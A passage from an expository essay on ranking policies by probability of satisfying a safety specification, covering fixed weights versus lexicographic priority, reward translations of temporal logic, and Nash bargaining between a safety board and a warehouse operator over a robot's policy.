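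With a finite penalty w, a risk of e lowers the score by w × e, so any larger secondary gain justifies the risk. At w = 1,000,000, a one-in-a-million risk lowers the score by 1 unit, and a gain of 2 units outweighs it. If w is raised to a billion, the gain has to exceed 1,000 units to justify the same risk.

A fixed weight w still gives a useful guarantee if the secondary utility of a whole run can't vary by more than R. A policy that maximises v + wp scores at least as high as the safest policy, so w times its shortfall in p is at most its advantage in v, which is at most R. The shortfall is therefore at most R/w in every environment. With R = 1,000 and w = 1,000,000, the policy's p is within 0.001 of the best attainable value. The fixed weight limits the extra risk that secondary gains can justify, although it doesn't create a strict priority.

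### When every finite weight leaves some risk

Knowing the environment doesn't help if small risks bring disproportionately large gains. Suppose a robot can move at any speed s from 0 to 1, its secondary utility is s, and its probability of hitting someone is s². Then p = 1 − s², and the attainable secondary utility is v = √(1 − p). The robot's score is

s + w(1 − s²).

For w of at least 1/2, the score is highest where its slope, 1 − 2ws, is zero. This gives a speed of 1/(2w) and a violation risk of 1/(4w²). At w = 1,000, the risk is 0.00000025. A larger weight reduces the risk further, but no finite weight brings it to zero, whereas the lexicographic rule does so by keeping the robot still.

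Moving at speed s gains s at a risk of s², so the gain per unit of risk is 1/s. For any w, this ratio exceeds w at a low enough speed. If the robot could move only at multiples of 0.01, the best ratio would be 100, and any w above 100 would keep it still. The earlier proof applies to these speeds but fails for the continuous range, because the differences in p then have no smallest positive value.

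### Turning temporal logic into rewards

A designer who uses v + wp must be able to evaluate p. Learning algorithms usually maximise rewards that arrive step by step, so to use one, the designer must translate φ into rewards.

The obvious way to translate φ into rewards is to give a reward each time the automaton for φ registers progress, which must happen infinitely often for the run to satisfy φ. But this rewards frequent progress instead of certain progress. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that makes progress at every step but has a 0.5 chance of never satisfying φ. If the second policy gets no reward when it fails, its average reward is 0.5 per step, against 0.1 for the first, even though the first satisfies φ with probability p = 1.

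Their own translation removes this advantage. Each time the run makes progress, it moves with probability 1 − ζ to a final state, which is the only source of reward. A run that makes progress forever reaches this state with probability one, but a run that makes progress only a few times may also reach it. The reward can therefore exceed p, but by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of progress steps before the run settles into its long-term behaviour.

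Hahn and colleagues use an argument much like the one for w. Only finitely many policies need comparing, so there is a smallest gap between the best p and the next best, and a ζ close enough to one keeps the overstatement below that gap. How close ζ must be depends on the model. Suppose one policy has p = 0.9, and another makes progress 20 times and then certainly fails. The second reaches the special state with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, so it ranks higher unless ζ is above about 0.891. If it made progress 2,000 times before failing, ζ would have to be above about 0.9988.

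If some policy has p = 1, then in theory every ζ between 0 and 1 selects a policy with p = 1, but learning from samples is less reliable. In one of Hahn and colleagues' experiments, the system chose between a path that led to success and one that made progress at first but later failed. At low values of ζ, the learning algorithm rated the two paths about equally and chose between them at random, so p was 0.5. At higher values, it identified the successful path, and p rose to 1.

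Discounting causes a similar problem. If reaching a goal at step k earns γᵏ, a policy that reaches it at step 1 with probability 0.9 scores higher than one that reaches it at step 100 for certain, unless γ is above about 0.9989. Alur and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, proved that no translation into discounted rewards preserves the best policy in every model. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, note that many learning algorithms become less stable as γ approaches one.

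### Average rewards without a threshold

The long-run average translation from the previous section avoids a model-dependent parameter, but its rewards need memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* illustrates this with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current move, a car that visits once and then stays at home has the same long-run average as one that never leaves, because a single visit doesn't affect an infinite average.

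The translation therefore uses a reward machine, a small automaton that sets the rewards. The machine records the progress of φ and every transition seen so far. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the run stays within a set of states and actions that, on the evidence so far, will satisfy φ. A policy's average reward never exceeds its p, and some policy has an average reward equal to the highest attainable p. Any policy that maximises the average reward therefore also maximises p, whatever the transition probabilities.

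The machine can be exponentially large, although a smaller one is enough if the designer knows which transitions are possible. The algorithm that learns from the machine's rewards solves a series of discounted problems, with discount factors 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Although the translation is exact, the learning algorithm still depends on a threshold for the discount factor. The factor eventually passes this threshold, but the learner can't tell when.

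Kazemi and colleagues translate a narrower class of specifications, those that no finite beginning of a run can violate. This class includes "visit the dock infinitely often" but not "never collide". They also add a secondary goal, which their method maximises among the policies with the highest p.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns the probability of reaching a goal without translating it into discounted or average rewards. The algorithm fixes the value of goal states at 1 and of dead ends at 0. After each sampled action, it moves its estimate for that action towards the undiscounted value of the state that followed. It needs no parameter that depends on the transition probabilities. The convergence proof requires that the system can't postpone the end of a run forever, which a standard reduction can ensure. But the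 guarantee holds only in the limit, and the algorithm doesn't use secondary utility to break ties.

### An explicit exchange rate

Freire and Delgado argue that planners should state how much cost they will accept for a higher chance of success. In their river example, a person can swim across near a waterfall or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. If plans are ranked by probability of success before cost, the bridge always ranks higher, since swimming carries some risk from every starting point. They prove that ranking plans this way can mean accepting an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small increase in probability.

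Their alternative, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives a run of total cost C the utility

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't.

The secondary utility u is bounded and falls as the cost C rises. The expected value is E[u(C)] + Kp, which is the weighted sum v + wp with v = E[u(C)] and w = K.

If K exceeds the range R of u, every run that reaches the goal is better than every run that misses it, whatever their costs. That is a priority among outcomes, not among lotteries, so it doesn't violate continuity. A policy with probability p′ can still beat one with a higher probability p, but only if

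p′/p > K/(K + R).

With R = 1 and K above 89, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 beats one that succeeds with probability 0.89, even if the first costs 1,000 times as much. With K = R, a policy that is certain to succeed can lose only to one that succeeds with probability at least one half.

Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a river 5 squares wide and 100 long, with a current that carried the swimmer downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. They used u(C) = e^(−0.1C), and with K = 1 the optimal policies reached the other side with a probability above 0.96 in all three cases. With the strongest current, however, GUBS had a lower probability of success than a fixed penalty or discounting at the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the shape of u, and a flatter u improved the results.

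The shape of u also makes the exchange rate depend on how much the run has already cost. With K = 30, finishing at a cost of 10 instead of 20 justifies a risk of about 0.8%, but finishing at 100 instead of 110 justifies a risk of only about one in a million. The best action can therefore depend on past costs as well as the current state, which *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* treats as a drawback because a planner has to keep track of those costs.

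### Constraints, penalties and lexicographic optimisation

Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of choosing a policy with cost C and risk R, where R now stands for the risk of violating φ:

| Method | What it minimises | Result in their path example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | C, subject to R ≤ δ | Safe path if δ = 0; otherwise the path can cross the unsafe region |
| Penalty | C + λR | Shorter path, partly through the unsafe region |
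| Lexicographic | R first, then C | Safe path |

In the example, C is the length of the path and R is the length of the part inside the unsafe region. The penalty method's result depends on λ. Suppose the region is a disc whose edge counts as safe. Replacing a straight stretch inside the disc with the arc around its edge makes that stretch at most π/2 times as long, so the penalty method selects the safe path for any λ above π/2 − 1, or about 0.57.

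Their diagram of the penalty method thus shows an outcome that is possible at a given λ but need not occur at every λ. A finite penalty leaves some avoidable risk if it is too small or if the gain per unit of risk has no upper limit, as in the speed example.

### Should designers state a rate?

A designer who prefers Timid to Steady accepts an enormous loss of work for each collision avoided, whether or not she states the rate. Stating it lets other people examine the trade-off. If w appears in the design documents, for example, a regulator can ask why it isn't ten times higher or lower.

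*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013) takes the opposite approach and looks for plans that succeed with probability at least 1 − ε. It follows engineering practice for risky systems, where specifying a utility function may be infeasible or undesirable. But like Telser's cap, this limit implies a rate, which is zero when the probability of failure is below ε and infinite when it is above.

A more serious objection is that any stated rate will be exploited somewhere. At w = 1,000,000, someone could offer the system 2 units for each of a million independent one-in-a-million risks. The system would accept them all, lowering p from 1 to about 0.37 but raising its score from 1 million to about 2.37 million. The designer would have reason to object only if w was too low or the gains weren't worth 2 units each. Both mistakes are likely, and a system that searches through many policies will tend to find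 cases where the designer overstated a gain. The lexicographic rule is safer in this respect, because an overstated gain can only affect its choice between policies with equal p, but it is just as vulnerable to an underestimated risk. A bargaining partner who knows w can also offer just enough to make the system accept a risk.

Limiting secondary utility answers much of this objection. If gains over the whole run can add at most 1,000 units, all the offers together can lower p by no more than 0.001 at w = 1,000,000, and by no more than one in a million at w = 1,000,000,000. The limit has to cover the whole run, because a limit that reset daily would allow the same loss every day. One drawback is that the system would treat a gain worth a million units as worth at most 1,000.

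The case for an open rate is strongest when every useful policy carries some risk, as with Steady and Timid. If some useful policies have p = 1 and φ is a "never" specification, no weight is needed once the unsafe actions are deleted.

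## What happens when a party with a hard requirement enters Nash bargaining?

The rankings so far belong to a single decision-maker, but often two parties have to agree on a policy. Suppose a safety board and a warehouse operator are negotiating over a robot's policy, and φ is "the robot never injures anyone". The operator cares only about throughput, in parcels per hour. If the talks fail, the robot stays parked in a busy aisle, where it moves no parcels and people may trip over it.

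| Outcome | p | Operator's throughput |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.90 | 0 |
| Slow policy | 1 | 2 |
| Fast policy | 0.92 | 10 |

The parties can also agree on a lottery between policies. Whether the board secures p = 1 depends on how it ranks policies and on what happens without an agreement. The results for this example were derived from the definitions of the bargaining solutions, not taken from a published source.

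### Nash's model

The standard theory of bargaining comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He assumes that two people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each has an expected utility function, so every possible agreement can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the two utilities. These points form the bargaining set. The disagreement point, (d₁, d₂), gives their utilities if they don't cooperate.

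Nash requires the bargaining set to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. It must also be compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. He considers only cases in which both people could gain from an agreement. A solution then has to meet three conditions:

- Efficiency. No other available point gives both people more.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the bargaining set shrinks but still contains the solution, the solution stays the same.
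- Symmetry. If swapping the two people leaves the bargaining set unchanged, they gain equally.

The zero and unit of each utility scale are arbitrary, so changing them must not change the agreement. Nash proves that only one solution meets all these conditions, the point that gives both people a gain and maximises the product

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine goods. In the solution, Bill trades away his ball, among other things, and gains 12 while Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56.

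Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, shows that individual rationality can replace efficiency without changing the result. Individual rationality here requires only that each person ends up better off than at the disagreement point.

### A board that ranks by p

Suppose the board follows the probability rule, so its utility is p. It gains 0.10 from the slow policy and 0.02 from the fast one, while the operator gains 2 and 10. A lottery that selects the slow policy with probability λ and the fast one otherwise has the product

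(0.02 + 0.08λ)(10 − 8λ) = 0.2 + 0.64λ(1 − λ).

The Nash product is highest at λ = 1/2, so the Nash solution is an even lottery between the two policies, with p = 0.96 and a throughput of 6. Its product is 0.36, compared with 0.2 for either policy alone.

To apply Nash's proof here, we measure the board's gain in units of 0.06 and the operator's in units of 6. The even lottery then becomes the point (1, 1), the slow policy (5/3, 1/3), and the fast policy (1/3, 5/3). Swapping the parties leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, so symmetry and efficiency together select (1, 1). When the set isn't symmetric, Nash encloses it in a larger symmetric set, finds the solution there, and uses independence of irrelevant alternatives to show that it also solves the original problem.

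The best-known alternative to Nash's solution comes from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. As Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) explain in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, it replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom, which requires, roughly, that a party not lose when the available options improve in its favour. The solution expresses each party's gain as a share of the most it could gain from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point, and makes the smaller share as large as possible. Here the largest possible gains are 0.10 and 10, and the even lottery gives each party 60% of its maximum, so the two solutions coincide.

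The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ if the parties lose the fast policy but can use a medium one with p = 0.96 and a throughput of 6. Nash's solution stays at those values, because the point it selected before is still available. But the operator's largest possible gain has fallen from 10 to 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to a lottery with a 37.5% chance of the slow policy and a 62.5% chance of the medium one. This lottery has p = 0.975 and a throughput of 4.5, and gives each party 75% of its maximum. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote William Thomson's objection to Nash's axiom, which supports such a move. If the options shrink in a way that hurts one party in particular, he asks, why shouldn't the compromise also move against that party?

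With three or more parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can waste possible gains. In one of Goel and Krishnaswamy's examples, it gives three people 0.6 each even though they could agree on 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7.

### What continuity and independence contribute

Nash derives each person's utility function from five assumptions about preferences over lotteries. Two are completeness and transitivity, and a third says that mixing equally good lotteries gives a lottery that is just as good. The fourth is the indifferent-mixture version of continuity, which says that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. (The printed text says "as good as C", which is trivially true, but Nash evidently means B.) The fifth is substitution, which says that two equally good lotteries remain equally good when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.

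Continuity lets a single real number represent each lottery, so two people's gains can be multiplied. Independence makes the utility of a mixture the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts. A lottery between two agreements therefore lies on the straight line between their points, which makes the bargaining set convex. Nash's proof relies on this convexity after rescaling utilities so that the largest product of gains is 1, at the point (1, 1). If his enclosing set left out some attainable point, the line from that point to (1, 1) would contain an attainable point with a product above 1, which is a contradiction.

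Taken literally, however, Nash's five assumptions don't guarantee a utility function that averages over mixtures. The pass-or-fail rule satisfies all five, as the earlier account of the axioms implies, yet it ranks a mixture of a compliant policy and a non-compliant one no higher than the non-compliant one. A utility function that averages would put the mixture strictly between them. Herstein and Milnor's closed-set version of continuity excludes the pass-or-fail rule and so provides the missing guarantee.

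### Attainable probabilities form a convex set

If both parties' goals are specifications and each party ranks policies by the probability of satisfying its own specification, the bargaining set has the shape that Nash bargaining requires. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) study which combinations of satisfaction probabilities a single policy can achieve. One of their examples is a server with two clients, where each client's specification requires that every request it sends eventually gets a response. Raising the probability for one client may lower it for the other.

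In the simplest model, a controller has three actions and two goals. The first action reaches only the first goal, with probability 0.6. The second reaches only the second goal, with probability 0.8. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. By choosing among the actions at random, the controller can achieve any weighted average of the pairs (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). If two parties bargained over this model with a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution would be (0.5, 0.5), with a product of 0.25. No lottery is needed, because mixing in either of the other actions lowers the product.

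The same holds in any model, because mixing two policies averages the probabilities of all the specifications at once. Etessami and colleagues prove convexity for goals of the form "reach one of these states" with a different method that also gives an algorithm. Their variables are the expected numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. The expected number of departures from a state must equal the expected number of arrivals plus the probability of starting there. These conditions are linear equations, and the probability of reaching a goal is also linear in the variables, so the achievable probabilities form a convex set with flat sides. More general specifications reduce to this case.

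The algorithm decides in time polynomial in the size of the model whether a given combination of probabilities is achievable. Listing the whole frontier can take much longer, since the number of corners may grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. But one can approximate the frontier to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time.

Etessami and colleagues also treat questions that depend only on whether probabilities equal zero or one. Their method can decide whether some policy satisfies φ with probability one and the other party's specification with positive probability. It prunes the model much as the earlier checking algorithm does, then checks whether the other party's specification still has a chance of being satisfied in the pruned model. In a negotiation with a pass-or-fail party, this determines whether any agreement meets the requirement and still gives the other side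 something.

The operator's expected throughput averages in the same way as p, so the set of attainable pairs of p and throughput is also convex. But it may not be compact. In the earlier delivery example, a robot earned more each time it postponed the delivery by one step, but had p = 0 if it postponed forever. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), waiting longer always raises the product of p and the reward towards 10. No policy reaches 10, so the Nash solution doesn't exist, even though both parties have ordinary expected utilities.

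### A pass-or-fail board

Now suppose the board follows the pass-or-fail rule, with utility 1 if p = 1 and 0 otherwise. The slow policy gives the point (1, 2) and the fast policy gives (0, 10). The even lottery between them has p = 0.96, so it gives (0, 6) rather than the midpoint (0.5, 6), which a convex set would contain. Every attainable point except the slow policy's gives the board utility 0.

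The Nash product is 1 × 2 = 2 for the slow policy and 0 for every other policy, so Nash bargaining selects the slow policy. It would do so even if that policy moved only one parcel every thousand hours, because the product would be 0.001, which is still more than 0. The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula also selects the slow policy.

Nash's theorem doesn't justify this result, because the bargaining set isn't convex. The much weaker condition that both parties gain from the agreement is enough, because the board gains only under the slow policy.

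The board gets p = 1 because it is indifferent between all values of p below one, while a board that cares about those differences gets 0.96. A board that cares therefore has an incentive to pretend that it doesn't. Nash's model rules this out by assuming that each party knows the other's preferences, but a real operator might not believe a claim that raises the board's share.

Pass-or-fail ranking has a drawback when compliance is impossible, because all failing outcomes rank equally. If the slow policy weren't available, the board would regard the fast policy as no better than the disagreement outcome, even though the fast policy raises p from 0.90 to 0.92.

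### Strict priority is not enough

The lexicographic rule might seem to offer the best of both, since it gives p strict priority but still distinguishes p = 0.92 from 0.90. Suppose the board puts p first and also values each parcel per hour as one unit of secondary utility. Its utility is then Ip + v, where I is an infinite number, as in the earlier account of infinite weights. The product for the lottery with weight λ on the slow policy is

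I(0.02 + 0.08λ)(10 − 8λ) + (10 − 8λ)².

The term with I is the product for a board that ranks by p alone, and its maximum is again at λ = 1/2. Any other real value of λ lowers this term by a positive multiple of I, which no change in the finite term can offset. So the lexicographic board also ends up with the even lottery and p = 0.96.

Because the board's utility vectors don't reduce to one real number, Nash's theorem again doesn't apply directly. But the answer doesn't depend on which infinite number we choose or which multiple of p we add to the second coordinate, since neither choice changes where the leading term is largest.

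Finite weights show why priority adds so little. If the board's utility is wp + v, the best λ is

(w − 250)/(2w − 200) for w above 250,

and the fast policy wins outright at smaller weights. At w = 1,000, p is about 0.953, and at w = 10,000 it is about 0.959. As w grows, p approaches 0.96 but never passes it. Multiplying a party's utility by a constant doesn't affect Nash's solution, and for large w the board's utility is almost exactly w times p. The large factor therefore cancels. Caring more intensely about safety doesn't make the operator concede more, because the solution never compares the strength of one party's feelings with the other's.

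The operator's leverage comes from the disagreement point, where p = 0.90. By its own standards, the board wants nothing more urgently than to avoid that outcome, and the fast policy is strictly better for it.

### When disagreement means shutdown

Suppose the robot is switched off and removed if the talks fail, so the disagreement point is (1, 0). Any party that puts p first will then block every agreement with p below 1, whichever rule it follows. The fast policy would lower p from 1 to 0.92, and even a lottery with a small chance of that policy would lower p.

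If the board values only p, Nash's model no longer applies, because it assumes that both parties could gain and the board already has the highest possible p. The product of the parties' gains is zero under both the slow policy and shutdown. Nash's efficiency condition doesn't separate them either, because it excludes an agreement only if another is better for both parties. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would require dividing by the board's largest possible gain, which is zero. A stronger efficiency condition, which excludes an agreement if another is better for one party and no worse for the other, would select the slow policy.

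A lexicographic board that also values throughput gains from the slow policy, which keeps p at 1 and adds 2 units of secondary utility. The operator also gains 2 units, and the slow policy is the Nash solution in this case.

With a finite weight w, such a board would accept the fast policy in place of shutdown only if

0.92w + 10 > w, so w < 125.

A board with a larger weight may still accept a lottery that includes the fast policy. At w = 150, the fast policy alone would leave the board 2 units worse off than shutdown, while the slow policy would leave it 2 units better off. The Nash solution is a lottery with a 1/8 chance of the fast policy and a 7/8 chance of the slow one. The board gains 1.5 and the operator gains 3, so the product of their gains is 4.5, compared with 4 under the slow policy alone. The solution becomes the slow policy for certain only when w is at least 200.

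| Board's weight on p | p agreed if disagreement has p = 0.90 | p agreed if disagreement is shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Infinite | 0.96 | 1 |

A weight of 200 is therefore enough for p = 1 when disagreement is safe, but even an infinite weight is not enough when disagreement is dangerous.

Disagreement doesn't have to be perfectly safe for this to happen. Let d be the value of p without an agreement. For a board that ranks by p or puts it first, the Nash solution in this example has

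p = 0.51 + d/2

for d between 0.82 and 0.98. Each increase of 0.01 in the safety of the disagreement outcome raises the agreed p by 0.005, and once d reaches 0.98, the solution is the slow policy. How a designer might use this to protect a requirement is a question about the bargaining procedure.

### Bargaining without lotteries

The bargaining set can also be non-convex because the parties can't randomise. For example, a regulator might refuse to certify a robot whose policy depends on a coin toss. The board that ranks by p and the operator then have to choose either the slow policy or the fast one, without a lottery between them. Both policies have a Nash product of 0.2, so Nash's formula no longer gives a single answer.

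Economists usually deal with this by letting the solution be a set of agreements. Nakada and Nakamura credit Mamoru Kaneko's 1980 work, and later work by Yongsheng Xu and Naoki Yoshihara, with establishing the central role of Arrow's choice axiom in this setting. The axiom adapts Nash's independence condition to set-valued solutions. If new options are added and the solution still includes some of the old ones, those must be exactly the old options it selected before. The anthology *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games* includes an article by Lin Zhou on Nash's theory without convexity and one by John Conley and Simon Wilkie that extends the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

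Nakada and Nakamura think that Arrow's axiom can be too strict. Suppose an engineer finds an express policy with p = 0.92 and a throughput of 11. It is better for the operator than the fast policy and equally good for the board. Its product is 0.22, so Nash's solution now drops both of the old policies. But an arbitrator who found the slow and fast policies hard to compare might reasonably replace the fast one with the express one and keep the slow one. Arrow's axiom forbids dropping one of two previously selected options while keeping the other.

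Nakada and Nakamura's "coarse" solutions can keep more than one agreement. An arbitrator could, for example, use two weighted products, one that raises the board's gain to the power 0.6 and the operator's to the power 0.4, and one with the powers reversed. The arbitrator rejects an agreement only if both products are higher for some other agreement. Both are higher for the express policy than for the fast one, so the fast policy is rejected. One product is higher for the express policy and the other is higher for the slow policy, so both policies remain. Nakada and Nakamura prove that every coarse solution includes all the agreements that some weighted version of Nash's product selects.

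A coarse solution helps a board with a hard requirement only if something else then selects the slow policy from the list. For a pass-or-fail board, their model selects the slow policy, because it is the only agreement that gives every party a positive gain, as the model requires.

### A definition without utility numbers

Another approach drops expected utility. *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) defines the solution directly in terms of preferences over agreements and the risk of failing to reach one. Let qx be a lottery that yields agreement x with probability q and disagreement otherwise. An agreement y is an ordinal Nash solution if, for every x and every q from 0 to 1 such that one party strictly prefers qx to y, the other party finds qy at least as good as x.

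Suppose y is on the table and one party would rather demand x, at some risk that the talks collapse, than accept y. For y to be the solution, the other party must be willing to take the same risk to keep y. With expected utility, this definition is equivalent to Nash's. Rubinstein and colleagues also apply it to a family of preferences outside expected utility, and characterise the solution with revised versions of Nash's axioms.

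The fast policy fails the test when the board ranks by p. The board could demand the even lottery at a 50% risk of collapse, which would raise p by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.02 under the fast policy. The operator would do better to concede and get 6 than to insist on the fast policy at the same risk and get an average of 5. The even lottery passes the test. If the board demands the slow policy instead, it will accept only a risk of collapse below 40%. At any such risk, the operator would average more than 3.6 by holding out for the lottery, compared with 2 from the slow policy. The operator's demands for a different outcome fail in the same way.

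The definition doesn't require continuity, so we can also apply it to hard requirements, although this goes beyond the cases that Rubinstein and colleagues describe. When the board's preferences are lexicographic, the even lottery is the only agreement that passes every test. This confirms the earlier result without using infinite numbers.

For the pass-or-fail board, the definition gives a very different result from the product formula. Both the slow policy and the fast policy are solutions. To challenge the fast policy, the board would have to demand the slow one. With the original disagreement point, any risk of collapse brings p below one, so the board regards a risky demand as no better than the fast policy. It would demand the slow policy only if there were no risk, and the operator, also facing no risk, would refuse. Every agreement with a throughput of at least 2 is likewise a solution.

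The pass-or-fail board benefits from valuing only compliance under the product formula, but it has no credible way to insist on compliance under the ordinal definition. I think the ordinal result is the better guide to negotiations that can break down, because it depends on what the board would risk, while the product result depends on a zero in a formula whose justification requires a convex set.

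### Infinite stakes in games

Nash's bargaining solution follows from axioms, so it doesn't require a model of the parties' moves. But the disagreement point may depend on what each party does after the talks fail, and predicting this usually requires an equilibrium, in which neither party can do better by changing only its own strategy. With ordinary expected utilities, every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise.

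Many economists believed that this remained true without continuity, until Fishburn published *On the Foundations of Game Theory* in 1971. In his counterexample, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the row player receives a utility vector. The column player wants that vector to be as low as possible, and both players compare vectors lexicographically.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
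| Top | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

If there is any chance that the column player picks Left, the row player's best reply is to pick Top for certain. The column player's best reply to Top is Right. The row player's best reply to Right is Bottom, and the column player then switches to Left. The cycle never ends, even if the players randomise.

The row player doesn't even have a best cautious strategy. If Top has probability r > 0, the worst result is (0, 1 − r), so a smaller positive r is always better, but at r = 0 the worst result drops to (0, 0). The runner in the snowball game faced the same discontinuity, but because of the game's rules rather than the player's preferences. If we replace the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the numbers w and 1, the game has an equilibrium in which the row player picks Top with probability 1/(w + 1). This probability approaches zero as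 w grows, and when w is infinite the game has no equilibrium in real probabilities.

In another of Fishburn's games, both players have a best cautious strategy, but there is still no equilibrium. The row player's first priority is to match the column player (Top with Left, Bottom with Right), and the second is to play Top. Each player's safest strategy is to choose between their two options at random with equal probability. In an ordinary matching game this is an equilibrium, because each player is then indifferent between their options. But here the row player's second priority breaks the tie in favour of Top, and the column player can exploit that by picking Right. Secondary preferences, which seem harmless in a decision by one person, remove the indifference that the equilibrium depends on.

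Fishburn concluded that game theory without the continuity axiom "is rather barren", but he shows that if a zero-sum game of this kind has several equilibria, they are all equally good and the players can combine strategies from different ones. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) mention later work by Skala on when equilibria exist in such games. But if failed talks between a lexicographic board and an operator led to a contest like either of Fishburn's two examples, there would be no equilibrium to fix the disagreement point, so we could not calculate the parties' gains for Nash's product.

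## Where in a bargaining procedure can a hard requirement be placed?

In the warehouse negotiation, a board that put p above everything else still got only p = 0.96 when failure to agree would have left the robot parked in a busy aisle. Nash's solution does not depend on how strongly a party feels, so placing a requirement in the board's preferences has limited effect. The same requirement can secure p = 1 if it limits which agreements are allowed.

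| Placement | What it guarantees | Axioms | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the policies before bargaining | p = 1 in every agreement | Nash's conditions hold among the permitted policies; as a ranking of all policies, the limit breaks independence and continuity | Whoever sets the agenda, such as a regulator |
| Reservation level | p = 1 if the party would really refuse anything less | Nash's conditions hold if each party's utility is an expected utility | The party itself |
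| Bargaining in tiers | p = 1 for every party's specification if one policy can satisfy them all | Nash's conditions hold in each tier; strict priority between tiers breaks continuity | Whoever decides which goals belong in the first tier |
| Threshold slightly below one | p ≥ 1 − δ | As for the limit, but preferences can also reverse | Whoever chooses δ |
| Finite exchange rate | No fixed p | All four axioms hold | Whoever sets the rate |

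The calculations for the warehouse below again follow from the definitions and do not come from a published source.

### A limit keeps the bargaining set convex

Suppose a regulator allows the board and the operator to agree only on policies with p = 1. Only the slow policy complies, so they choose it, however weak the board's bargaining position is.

Nash's theorem needs a convex bargaining set, and a limit of this kind preserves convexity. Let L and M be two permitted policies, each with p at least t. Their mixture has

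αp(L) + (1 − α)p(M) ≥ αt + (1 − α)t = t,

so it is permitted too. The parties' expected utilities average in the same way, so the attainable pairs of utilities still form a convex set. The set also keeps its edges, because policies with p exactly equal to t are permitted. The proof covers every threshold t, including t = 1.

Convexity fails if the same condition becomes the board's utility, as it did for the pass-or-fail board. Suppose the board's utility is 1 when p is at least t = 0.95 and 0 otherwise. A lottery with a 37.5% chance of the slow policy has p = 0.95 and a throughput of 7, which gives the point (1, 7). The fast policy gives (0, 10). An even mixture of the two has p = 0.935 and a throughput of 8.5, so it gives (0, 8.5) rather than the midpoint, (0.5, 8.5). With a pass-or-fail utility, the utility of a mixture need not equal the average of the utilities of the lotteries in it,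 whereas a limit removes some lotteries without changing the utilities of the others.

A limit changes the agreement more under some bargaining solutions than others. If the board ranks by p, a limit of 0.95 has no effect on Nash's solution, because the even lottery with p = 0.96 is still available. But the limit lowers the operator's largest possible gain from 10 to 7, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to a lottery with p of about 0.971 and a throughput of about 4.9.

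A limit can also block agreements that both parties want. If failed talks lead to shutdown and the board would give up 0.01 of p for half a parcel an hour, both parties prefer the fast policy to the slow one, but a limit of p = 1 rules out the fast policy. The agreement is then efficient only among the permitted policies.

The limit applies only to agreements, so failed talks may lead to a worse outcome than the agreements it forbids. If the slow policy didn't exist, a limit of p = 1 would rule out the fast policy, which has p = 0.92, and leave the robot in the aisle with p = 0.90. A regulator who imposes a limit should therefore make the fallback comply with it too, for example by requiring the operator to remove the robot if the talks fail.

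### A reservation level needs a safe fallback

A reservation level is the least that a party will accept. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder finds them acceptable. Each stakeholder i gives option j a utility uᵢ(j) between 0 and 1 and accepts a lottery x if

Σ xⱼuᵢ(j) ≥ τᵢ,

where xⱼ is the probability of option j and τᵢ is the stakeholder's minimum. Each minimum is a limit of the kind discussed above, so the lotteries that everyone accepts form a convex set.

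A lottery can be acceptable to everyone even if no single option is. In one example, three stakeholders have minimum utilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, and each of three options falls short for someone. A lottery that gives the options probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 yields expected utilities of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so all three accept it. A company might similarly send 90% of its traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a more robust one.

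As shown earlier, mixing can't help a stakeholder who requires p = 1, but this makes the requirement easy to identify. Choo and colleagues' algorithm finds each stakeholder's minimum from yes-or-no answers about proposed lotteries, and usually needs many questions to locate the point where the answer changes. If the minimum were known to be p = 1, one question about each option would be enough. When no lottery satisfies everyone, the algorithm proves it, and Choo and colleagues recommend adding safer options.

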